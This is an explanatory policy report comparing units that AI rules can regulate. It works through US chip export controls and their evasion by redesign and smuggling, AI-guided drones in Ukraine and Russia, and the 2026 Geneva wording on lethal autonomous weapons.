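# Choosing the regulated unit in AI rules: weapons, systems, models, compute and developers

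## What a regulated unit is and which ones AI rules can choose

Every law about a technology has to name what it applies to. Road law names vehicles and drivers, medicines law names drugs, and people broadly agree on what those words cover. Artificial intelligence has no such agreed object of regulation. Governments, diplomats and scholars have written or proposed AI rules that apply to weapons, computer chips, trained models, finished products, particular uses and companies, and each choice leaves some dangers outside the rule. The *regulated unit* is the thing whose features decide whether a rule applies. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, separates four parts of a law's scope: what it regulates, whom, where and when. The regulated unit determines the "what", but choosing it also affects the "whom".

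In 2014, diplomats in Geneva began informal talks on weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention. Formal talks began in 2017. The European Union's AI Act sorts products, models and uses into categories. Other American and European rules apply when a developer uses more than a stated amount of computation to train a model. The drafters had different dangers in mind, but the same software can now fall under all of these rules or none of them.

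### One drone, seven possible units

Suppose a workshop fits a small commercial drone with a computing module, an explosive, and software that recognises military vehicles. The workshop made the software by retraining a general vision model on footage from the front. That model was free to download, and its developer had trained it to find everyday objects in pictures.

Ukrainian firms do all of this routinely. A March 2025 study from CSIS, a Washington think tank, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes modules smaller than a bar of soap, each made up of a chip with embedded software and sometimes a camera. The modules fit small drones, long-range strike drones and gun turrets. A crew can turn one airframe into a bomber, a reconnaissance craft or a radio relay by swapping parts. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, explained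 in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) that most of the guidance algorithms derive from free open-source models. Some of the suppliers have no military background. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, Kakissis (2026) reported on a company that grew rich selling pet cameras and now equips drones with image recognition.

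In the Ukrainian drones that Bondar studied, a person chose the target and the software flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres. In July 2026, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), operators sent a Russian Molniya drone towards an area or target in Zaporizhzhia, and near a petrol station the drone itself picked the object to strike, probably propane tanks. Three people died. Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin inside, a civilian mini-computer made by Nvidia, with software trained to recognise certain categories of object, including petrol station infrastructure. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone that the German firm Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine, also uses Jetson Orin computers, and the company told CSIS that it keeps human operators in the loop. The Molniya therefore differs from the Vector in its software,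 its explosive and how much its operators left to the machine, but hardly in its computing hardware.

A drafter who wanted to prevent another such strike could regulate any link in the chain from chip to use, or the companies along it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) surveys rules for chips and training runs, which are near the start of that chain. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares rules for models, uses and companies, and favors rules for companies.

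| Unit | In the drone case | A rule or proposal that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The computing module | US export controls on advanced chips |
| Training run | The computation behind the vision model, and the retraining on war footage | Duties above a threshold of training compute |
| Model | The trained network, a file that anyone with a copy can run | EU duties for general-purpose AI models |
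| AI system | Module, camera, software and airframe working together | EU duties for products with certain purposes |
| Weapon | The armed drone and its ability to pick a target | The definition under discussion in Geneva |
| Use | Sending the drone against a petrol station | HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on automated decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters |
| Company | The chipmaker, the model's developer, the workshop | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for developers that spend over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research |

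Every link involves a company, usually a different one, so the developer of the vision model may never have heard of the workshop.

### Training a model and running it

The chain involves two kinds of computation, training and inference, and rules often count only one. *Training* produces the model. A developer feeds data through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, until the outputs are good enough. In *inference*, the finished model runs on new input. Breaking Defense described how Ukrainian companies train their guidance models on government computers, where the battlefield data stays, and then load the encrypted models onto drones. Inference happens on a small chip aboard the drone as each frame of video arrives.

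For a drone, the two are easy to tell apart, and both are cheap. The distinction matters more for large language models. Until 2024, developers got most of their gains by training bigger models on more data, so a regulator could use the size of the training run as a rough guide to a model's abilities. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that such a model does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason, with no further training. The same model file's abilities therefore depend on how much inference compute the operator pays for, which a threshold on training compute does not measure.

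### Trigger, duty-holder and object of the duty

Drafts of AI rules often make three choices in a single clause, such as "providers of large models shall test their models", and a reader may not notice that each choice could have been different. The *trigger* is the test that brings a unit under the rule. The *duty-holder* is the person, company or state that must obey the rule. The *object of the duty* is what the duty-holder must act on.

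Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a statute that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps in a computation). It could require that developer to watch for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. The trigger is a fact about a model, the duty-holder is a company, and the object of the duty is the company's handling of its own staff, so testing the model would not reveal whether the company had complied.

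Keeping the choices separate also removes some drafting problems. If a developer must publish a risk report for every new model, someone has to decide when a modified model counts as new, and developers modify, combine and extend their models all the time. If the trigger covers the developer instead, the statute can require a report at fixed intervals on whatever the developer is training, storing or offering, and nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. In the drone example, a ban on weapons that select their own targets has a clear enough trigger, but unless the text also names a duty-holder, it is unclear whether the workshop, the drone's manufacturer or the commander has broken it.

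### Five tests for a unit

Five questions help to compare the candidates: whether the unit tracks the harm, whether anyone can measure it before the harm occurs, how hard it is to redesign around, whether someone within legal reach is answerable for it, and how fast it goes out of date. Part of this list comes from legal scholarship. Schuett derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and American law and good legislative practice, including precision, practicability and flexibility. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, adds practical considerations about when a quantity can be measured and who can measure it.

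**Tracking the harm.** Given a rule's purpose, a definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that need no regulation and *under-inclusive* if it omits cases that do. Definitions of "AI" can have either fault. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined an AI system as software that uses certain listed techniques and generates outputs such as predictions or recommendations. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), teachers of AI at Deggendorf Institute of Technology objected that this covered almost all software. Definitions that require a machine to achieve its goals are under-inclusive because, as Schuett points out, they exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. He proposes that drafters drop the term and directly name the sources of risk, whether a technique, an application or a capability. That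 is better, but it does not solve the drone case, because a rule that named "object recognition" would also cover many harmless cameras.

Often the drafter cannot observe the risk and instead uses a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for it. This is a legitimate approach. American law requires closer supervision of banks with $250 billion or more in assets, although size is only a proxy for the damage a failing bank would do. The drawback, Bommasani and colleagues note, is that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a line at one point.

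Suppose 1,000 models exist and 20 of them could give real help to someone planning an attack. Nobody knows which 20, so the law uses training compute as a proxy. The drafter can set the compute threshold low, in the middle or high.

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered (over-inclusion) | Dangerous models missed (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
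| Low | 200 | 18 | 182 | 2 |
| Middle | 50 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| High | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the right balance depends on the duty. If the law requires a two-page notice, 182 needless notices may be acceptable when only two dangerous models are missed, but it would be absurd to require that many needless licences if each took a year to obtain. This is one reason Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute, if at all, as a simple first filter before closer scrutiny.

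Only a better proxy reduces both errors at once, and a proxy can also get worse even if the statute doesn't change. Suppose that a year later developers have learned to put the dangerous ability into smaller models, perhaps by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and 40 more models below the middle line now have it. The law still covers 15 dangerous models, but there are now 60, so its coverage has fallen from 75% to 25%.

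**When the unit can be measured.** A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test the model only once it exists and observe its effects on the public only after release. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a measure becomes available its determination time. This timing limits what a rule can require, because a company that learns only after release that it is covered cannot go back and choose its training data more carefully. In other fields, regulators can sometimes measure the source of harm directly and early. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can test a toy for lead before it is sold. AI has few equivalents so far. The things regulators can measure early, such as chips and computation, tend to be only distantly connected to the harm.

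It also matters who does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Widespread "null compliance" followed.

**Ease of redesign.** Any regulatory line gives people a reason to end up just outside it, so it matters how easily they can. A drone is cheap and easy to change. DroneXL (2026) put the price of one Ukrainian firm's vision modules at around $70, and the module has since gone from retrofit kits into a state-catalogued drone. A rule for drones that leave the factory with targeting software would miss the kits, and a rule for the kits would miss software that a soldier loads separately. A company that builds the largest models has fewer ways to avoid a rule. It might divide its research spending among subsidiaries so that none crosses the line, but Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and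 regulators already treat commonly controlled firms as one in banking and labour law, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

**A regulated unit needs someone the regulator can reach.** Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI development, all of which an American regulator can inspect and fine. The same regulator can reach Nvidia, yet Nvidia's civilian modules have turned up in several types of Russian weapon. Militarnyi reported that the Nvidia part in the V2U strike drone was inside a Chinese-made mini-computer, so there was at least one sale between Nvidia and the drone. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter, may be easy to find but unable to recall any copies. No product regulator can reach the people who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia, which leaves the law of war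 to govern their conduct.

A rule can go out of date when the thing it regulates changes. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that relied on training compute. The governor vetoed it in September, the same month that o1 showed a different way to make AI more capable. A rule's wording can go out of date as well as its numbers. Caputo observes that the EU's provisions on the most capable AI refer to "models", which made sense when they were drafted, but more of the risk may now come from systems and agents built from models. Finished systems change even faster. CSIS describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then updates every station remotely. A certification of such a system could therefore be out of date within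 a month. Companies change more slowly, which is a large part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating them.

None of the seven units does well on all five tests, and they fail in a fairly regular pattern. Ultralytics develops YOLO, a widely used family of object-detection models. Ultralytics' *Computer vision in healthcare* offers it for medical imaging and patient monitoring, and elsewhere the company lists military efforts among the uses of vision AI in drones. A fraudster could use a similar detector to extract details from stolen identity cards. The hospital, the army and the fraudster can all start from the same chips, training run and model file, so a rule written for any of those either burdens the hospital or fails to stop the other two. The differences appear in the finished system and its use, which are close to the harm, but at that stage redesign is easy and the person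 responsible may be unknown or abroad. Drafters in Geneva, Brussels and the American states have each chosen a different point along this chain, and all of them face the question of which units still work when the same software serves a hospital, a fraudster and an army.

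## Regulating hardware by its measured performance

The oldest way to regulate a dangerous technology is to name a physical object and limit some feature that an inspector can measure, such as a ship's weight or a missile's range. American controls on AI chips work the same way. A numerical limit leaves little room for argument about what the rule covers, but engineers can also design around it. Both warship designers and chip designers have built products that fall just within such limits.

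### Warships and missiles built up to the limit

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. They limited cruisers, the smaller ships that scouted and guarded trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could have. Few existing cruisers came near those limits, but within a few years the standard new cruiser in all five navies was about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns.

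The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted a ship's weight when ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel, so designers could add range with little increase in treaty tonnage. It defined aircraft carriers as ships above 10,000 tons. Japan designed a carrier, the Ryūjō, at about 8,000 tons, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 then brought small carriers under the limits. The London treaty also separated cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches from those with smaller guns, and gave Japan a tight allowance of the more heavily armed kind. Japan built four Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, on mountings with room for 8-inch turrets, and fitted the bigger guns after leaving the treaty system. Under the treaties, the signatories scrapped many battleships and suspended most new battleship building for over a decade, but the competition moved to ships and features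 with looser limits.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987 and which now has 35 members, uses range and payload together. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The payload limit is a proxy for the ability to deliver a nuclear warhead, because a simple early one weighed roughly 500 kg. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a published range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under both limits. BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia developed with India, had a published range of 290 km, which the partners extended after India joined the regime in 2016.

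Large drones fitted poorly into the categories of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, which put it in the strictest category with ballistic missiles, although it is slow, fairly easy to shoot down and normally returns from its missions. Buyers turned to China, which is not a member. In 2020 the United States unilaterally added speed as a third criterion and began to review some drones slower than 800 km/h case by case. Since September 2025 it has reviewed exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed military aircraft. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has launched by the thousands at Ukrainian cities, can fly well over 1,000 km but falls outside the strictest category because its warhead weighs only around 50 kg.

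### The first limits on AI chips

The American controls of October 2022 aimed to keep China from building advanced AI and supercomputers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* attributes the focus on chips to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties its commercial technology industry closely to its armed forces. The United States had tried regulating users, but turned to regulating hardware because a rule that named only military buyers would have been easy to evade.

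The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One was a processing score of 4,800, which combined operations per second with their precision. The other was an interconnect speed (the rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips) of 600 gigabytes per second. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so a slow interconnect should slow down the whole group. The limits closely matched Nvidia's existing A100 chip, which had a processing score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

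Nvidia had a substitute, the A800, ready the next month. It had the A100's full processing power but a slower interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. The H800 was a version of the newer, much faster H100 with the same reduction. BIS later conceded that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

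CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* blames two misjudgements by the drafters. They put too much weight on interconnect speed, which a manufacturer could understate or make "configurable" for the buyer to adjust after the sale. They also underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. Because the rule covered a chip only if it met both conditions, a designer needed to fail only one, and naturally chose the one that affected the customer least.

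### The 2023 formula, worked on one chip

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* notes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two other quantities. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. *Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Both describe a chip's speed, whereas training-compute thresholds are based on the total operations in a training run.

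Take the H100. Its peak rate is 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832 again. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from improving its position by quoting a different precision. The H100 has an area of 814 mm², so:

Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

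A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips and sold them as a set, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence. A lower tier with lighter requirements covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

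| Nvidia chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the main October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new formula. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the lower tier's first limit, and its density of 2.9 is just under the second. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, so the 2023 rule forced a far deeper cut in processing power than the 2022 rule had. But neither quantity covers memory. During inference, when a finished language model writes an answer, the chip must keep reading the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of that reading often limits how fast the model can answer. The H20 reads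 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350. This made it good for inference, though poor for training, just as developers were starting to get better answers by using more computation for inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, but it relented in July.

### What China may buy now

Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications to sell the stronger chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved a large group of these chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, calculated from AMD's published speed. Officials had fitted this limit to an existing chip, whereas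 the A800 was designed to fit a limit already in force.

Under this route, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, has almost no American sales and so almost no allowance, which gives chipmakers much less reason to design one. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment before the shipment leaves. The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, and the buyer must screen anyone who rents time on the chips.

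Chips sold under the rule passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Licensing formally remains available, and the presumption of denial still applies to faster chips such as Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

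Whether a chip export needs a licence now depends on where the customer or its parent company is based, as well as on the chip's performance and destination. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

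### Smuggling, renting and domestic chips

The legal way around a performance limit is to redesign the chip so that it complies. A buyer can also violate the limit, use restricted chips without owning them, or buy from a maker the limit doesn't cover.

Regulators lose some control over a chip each time it is resold. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would be about nine times the power of Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia, if the two estimates count power in the same way. The figure is uncertain because nobody can observe smuggling directly, but officials evidently consider the problem serious. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,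 where the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also cites reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed had $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

For years, restricted buyers found it easier to rent chips than to buy them. Export law controls the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge, but a company in Beijing that sends data to a computer in Malaysia and gets back a trained model has moved no chip across a border. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition firm on an American blacklist, rented access to A100s through third parties. The October 2023 package was already "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service", according to Rhodium Group's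 *All In*, but many lawyers doubted that BIS had the power to go further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to grant that power (see Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). By then, remote access had become "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

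BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. BIS (2026) announced that the November rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. The regulated unit is still the chip, and the duty falls on whoever exports it or passes it on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they need a licence if they know the chip will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. That threshold equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

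A rule that sets a threshold for a group of chips must define which chips belong to the group. This rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single whole, and Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would hurt a developer that wants to train one large model, because the chips must work together. It would matter much less for inference, where each user's question is a separate job that can go to any site. The rule therefore restricts training more than use, much as the 2023 formula did. It has already had commercial effects, with SemiAnalysis counting $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since it came out. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027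 to obtain a licence or stop serving them.

American officials have the least control over chips that China makes itself. The controls on chipmaking had tried to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a much more advanced 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Huawei now fills data centres with its Ascend AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines the campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. It estimates that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones are running there, which together match roughly 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

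Whether domestic chips defeat the American rule depends on what China needs them for. In December, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. The company says the chips carry large-scale user traffic, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). This is evidence that Huawei's chips can be used for inference, and with enough of them a model can reach as many people as one served from Nvidia's. It is weaker evidence that they can be used to train frontier models. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade between the two firms, since Huawei has no leading laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028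 or even 2027.

The shortage that pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei is also the best evidence that the controls work. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were much smaller. At around $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion quarter would amount to about 80,000 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued for years that American industry loses by giving up the Chinese market. The two sides disagree mainly about time. Controls slow China's access to computing power now, but they also guarantee Huawei customers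 who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Supporters therefore have to believe that the years gained outweigh the harm of helping to create a rival.

### Countable, scarce and made by few firms

A trained model is a file that its holder can copy in minutes and send electronically, while a chip such as the H100 is a physical object with a serial number, which the seller no longer has after the sale. American policy has come to reflect this difference. A January 2025 rule would have put some models' parameters under export control alongside chips, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule repealed the category for model parameters and extended the controls on chips.

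Large groups of chips are also hard to hide, because they give off heat. Cottier and Bye could not enter Horinger, so they bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. They used the type and size of each unit to estimate how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the power of the computers inside. They then combined the power estimate with Huawei's sales to estimate the likely number of chips. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Moving fans and water vapour suggested which buildings were in use. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is narrow enough to tell a major site from a minor one but too wide for an inspector to enforce a precise ceiling. The method also can't show what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington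 cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers and cloud providers have to identify their customers.

Regulators can restrict AI chips at several points in the supply chain where there are few suppliers. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, which only a few companies can make well. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to this memory. Epoch AI estimate that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. A handful of companies design the leading processors, and nearly all of them depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, whose factories use American technology. The United States asserts authority over foreign-made chips on that basis.

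Hardware does well or fairly well on three of the five tests. An official can measure the unit before any harm occurs, from a data sheet that a laboratory can check, and can reach the firms responsible, at least at the top of the supply chain. The results on redesign are mixed. Nvidia got round a badly chosen limit in about a month, but the 2023 formula forced it to sacrifice most of the chip's processing power in its next attempt, and the 2026 quota removes much of the benefit of redesigning.

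Hardware limits go out of date quickly. The TPP limit for chips sold to China was 4,800 in 2022, and four years later officials were willing to license chips at more than four times that figure. Ordinary products also eventually exceed a fixed limit as they improve. By 2023 Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, and the company released a slower version for Chinese gamers at about 4,700. BIS can revise its limits without a new statute, but a revision doesn't affect chips already sold, so China can still use the H800s it bought in 2023.

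The weakest point of this approach is its connection to harm, because TPP is a proxy for what a data centre might train, which is itself a proxy for what someone might do with the model. The limits also do not affect weapons that need little computing power. The largest version of the Jetson Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros, which the formula excludes. The module in the Molniya drone at Zaporizhzhia was therefore below 1,600, where the AI chip limits begin. It reached Russia despite separate American sanctions that restrict sales of such electronics to the country.

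## How the Geneva talks define an autonomous weapon

The text that diplomats in Geneva adopted on 4 September 2026 starts from the finished weapon and what it can do after launch. The Molniya drone would very probably count as an autonomous weapon under that text, even though its computer was below the chip limits.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 states parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) holds the formal talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2023 the parties asked the Group for elements of an "instrument" and deliberately left open whether that would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the three years of work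 that followed.

Paragraph 25 of the Group's report describes the weapons the rest of the text covers. Aurel Sari, a specialist in the law of war, analyses its wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a combination of at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together", and the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target. It must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Subparagraph (a) deals with how much a person may have decided beforehand, (b) with weapons used without killing anyone, and (c) with future changes to the wording.

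The drafters chose to call paragraph 25 a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), although several delegates called it a "definition". Pakistan's delegate explained the difference in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session's first morning. The paragraph sets the scope of the work but does not itself ban or permit anything. Other paragraphs prohibit the use of LAWS that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs conduct in war) and require human judgment and control over the rest. Paragraph 25 therefore determines which weapons these duties cover, and the duties fall mainly on states. France could accept a broad characterization because the text imposes its restrictions later.

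Those duties shrank during the talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Chair's December draft, would have barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. The Chair, In den Bosch, removed the corresponding paragraph on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall" and a weaker verb might have diluted existing law, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

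### From "integrated" to "operating together"

A weapon that acts by itself needs at least a sensor, a computer and something that does damage, and the drafters had to say how closely linked these parts must be. The November 2024 draft called a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) an "integrated combination", which a reader could take to mean a single machine. Later drafts changed this phrase and most of the others.

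| Version | How the parts belong together | What the system does | Role of death | Absent human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | Only in the name and in subparagraph B | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" |
| 5 June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can identify, select and engage" | Only in the name and in subparagraph (b) | "a human operating the system" |
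| 31 August 2026 | Components "that operate together" | "to identify, select and engage" | "with lethal force" | "a human being operating the system" |
| 4 September 2026 (adopted) | "operating together" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "in a way that results in loss of life" | "a human being operating the system" |

The phrase "functionally integrated" made clear that the parts did not need to be in a single unit. Mexico called the phrase crucial for that reason, and Russia wanted the text to cover systems whose sensors, command posts and weapons are separate units. Britain objected that the term had no settled meaning. The United States also rejected it, because the American delegation cared that the parts' functions were integrated, not what kind of integration it was. On the afternoon of 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch replaced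 it with "operate together", which he said "ultimately conveys the same meaning" in simpler language.

Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Under the old wording, he argues in EJIL: Talk!, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the system. The station does, however, operate together with the battery in the ordinary sense of the words. A drafter could still exclude it because it does nothing to identify, select or engage a target. It would be harder to exclude a surveillance drone or a program that proposes targets, even though Australia told the Group that the text was not meant to capture tools that only supply information. The looser phrase keeps developers from avoiding the definition simply by moving software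 from the drone to a server, but it leaves unclear which components count as part of the weapon, especially in a network.

### Capability instead of purpose

The redraft of 31 August also dropped the word "can", so that it described components operating together "to" identify, select and engage. Ireland complained that this might refer to what a system was designed for. Russia, Britain and Pakistan also wanted "can" back. India, which had earlier proposed "designed to", liked the new wording because it lay between that phrase and "can". The adopted text uses "is capable of", which clearly refers to what a system can do.

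China argued in the most detail for defining these weapons by their purpose. Its delegate gave the example of a weapon meant to light up or mark targets, which might in extreme circumstances hit and kill a person. China thought it absurd to treat such a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon, and proposed to cover a system only where it "is designed primarily to cause death to persons". In den Bosch answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which its makers built to shoot down aircraft but soldiers found to be an excellent anti-tank weapon. He added that intentions are not always clear.

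Before the Group adopted the paragraph, he said that "is capable of" should be read as applying to everything after it, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the primary function matters, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The Group had considered proposals that used those criteria and had not adopted them.

For a rule about cheap drones, a capability test is better than a purpose test. A maker could avoid a purpose test by describing the product differently, and many of the parts in Ukrainian and Russian drones come from civilian firms that designed them for something else. A state can check capability by testing the weapon. However, China's worry about over-inclusion is valid, and a software update can add the capability after the weapon has been tested.

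South Africa suggested requiring that the system can "positively identify" its target, in the hope of adding certainty. But the definition determines which weapons the rules cover, so the word "positively" could have excluded those that most need regulating. A drone that regularly mistakes tractors for tanks, for example, might not identify anything "positively". Schuett found the same fault in definitions of AI that require a machine to succeed. The adopted sentence does not include "positively".

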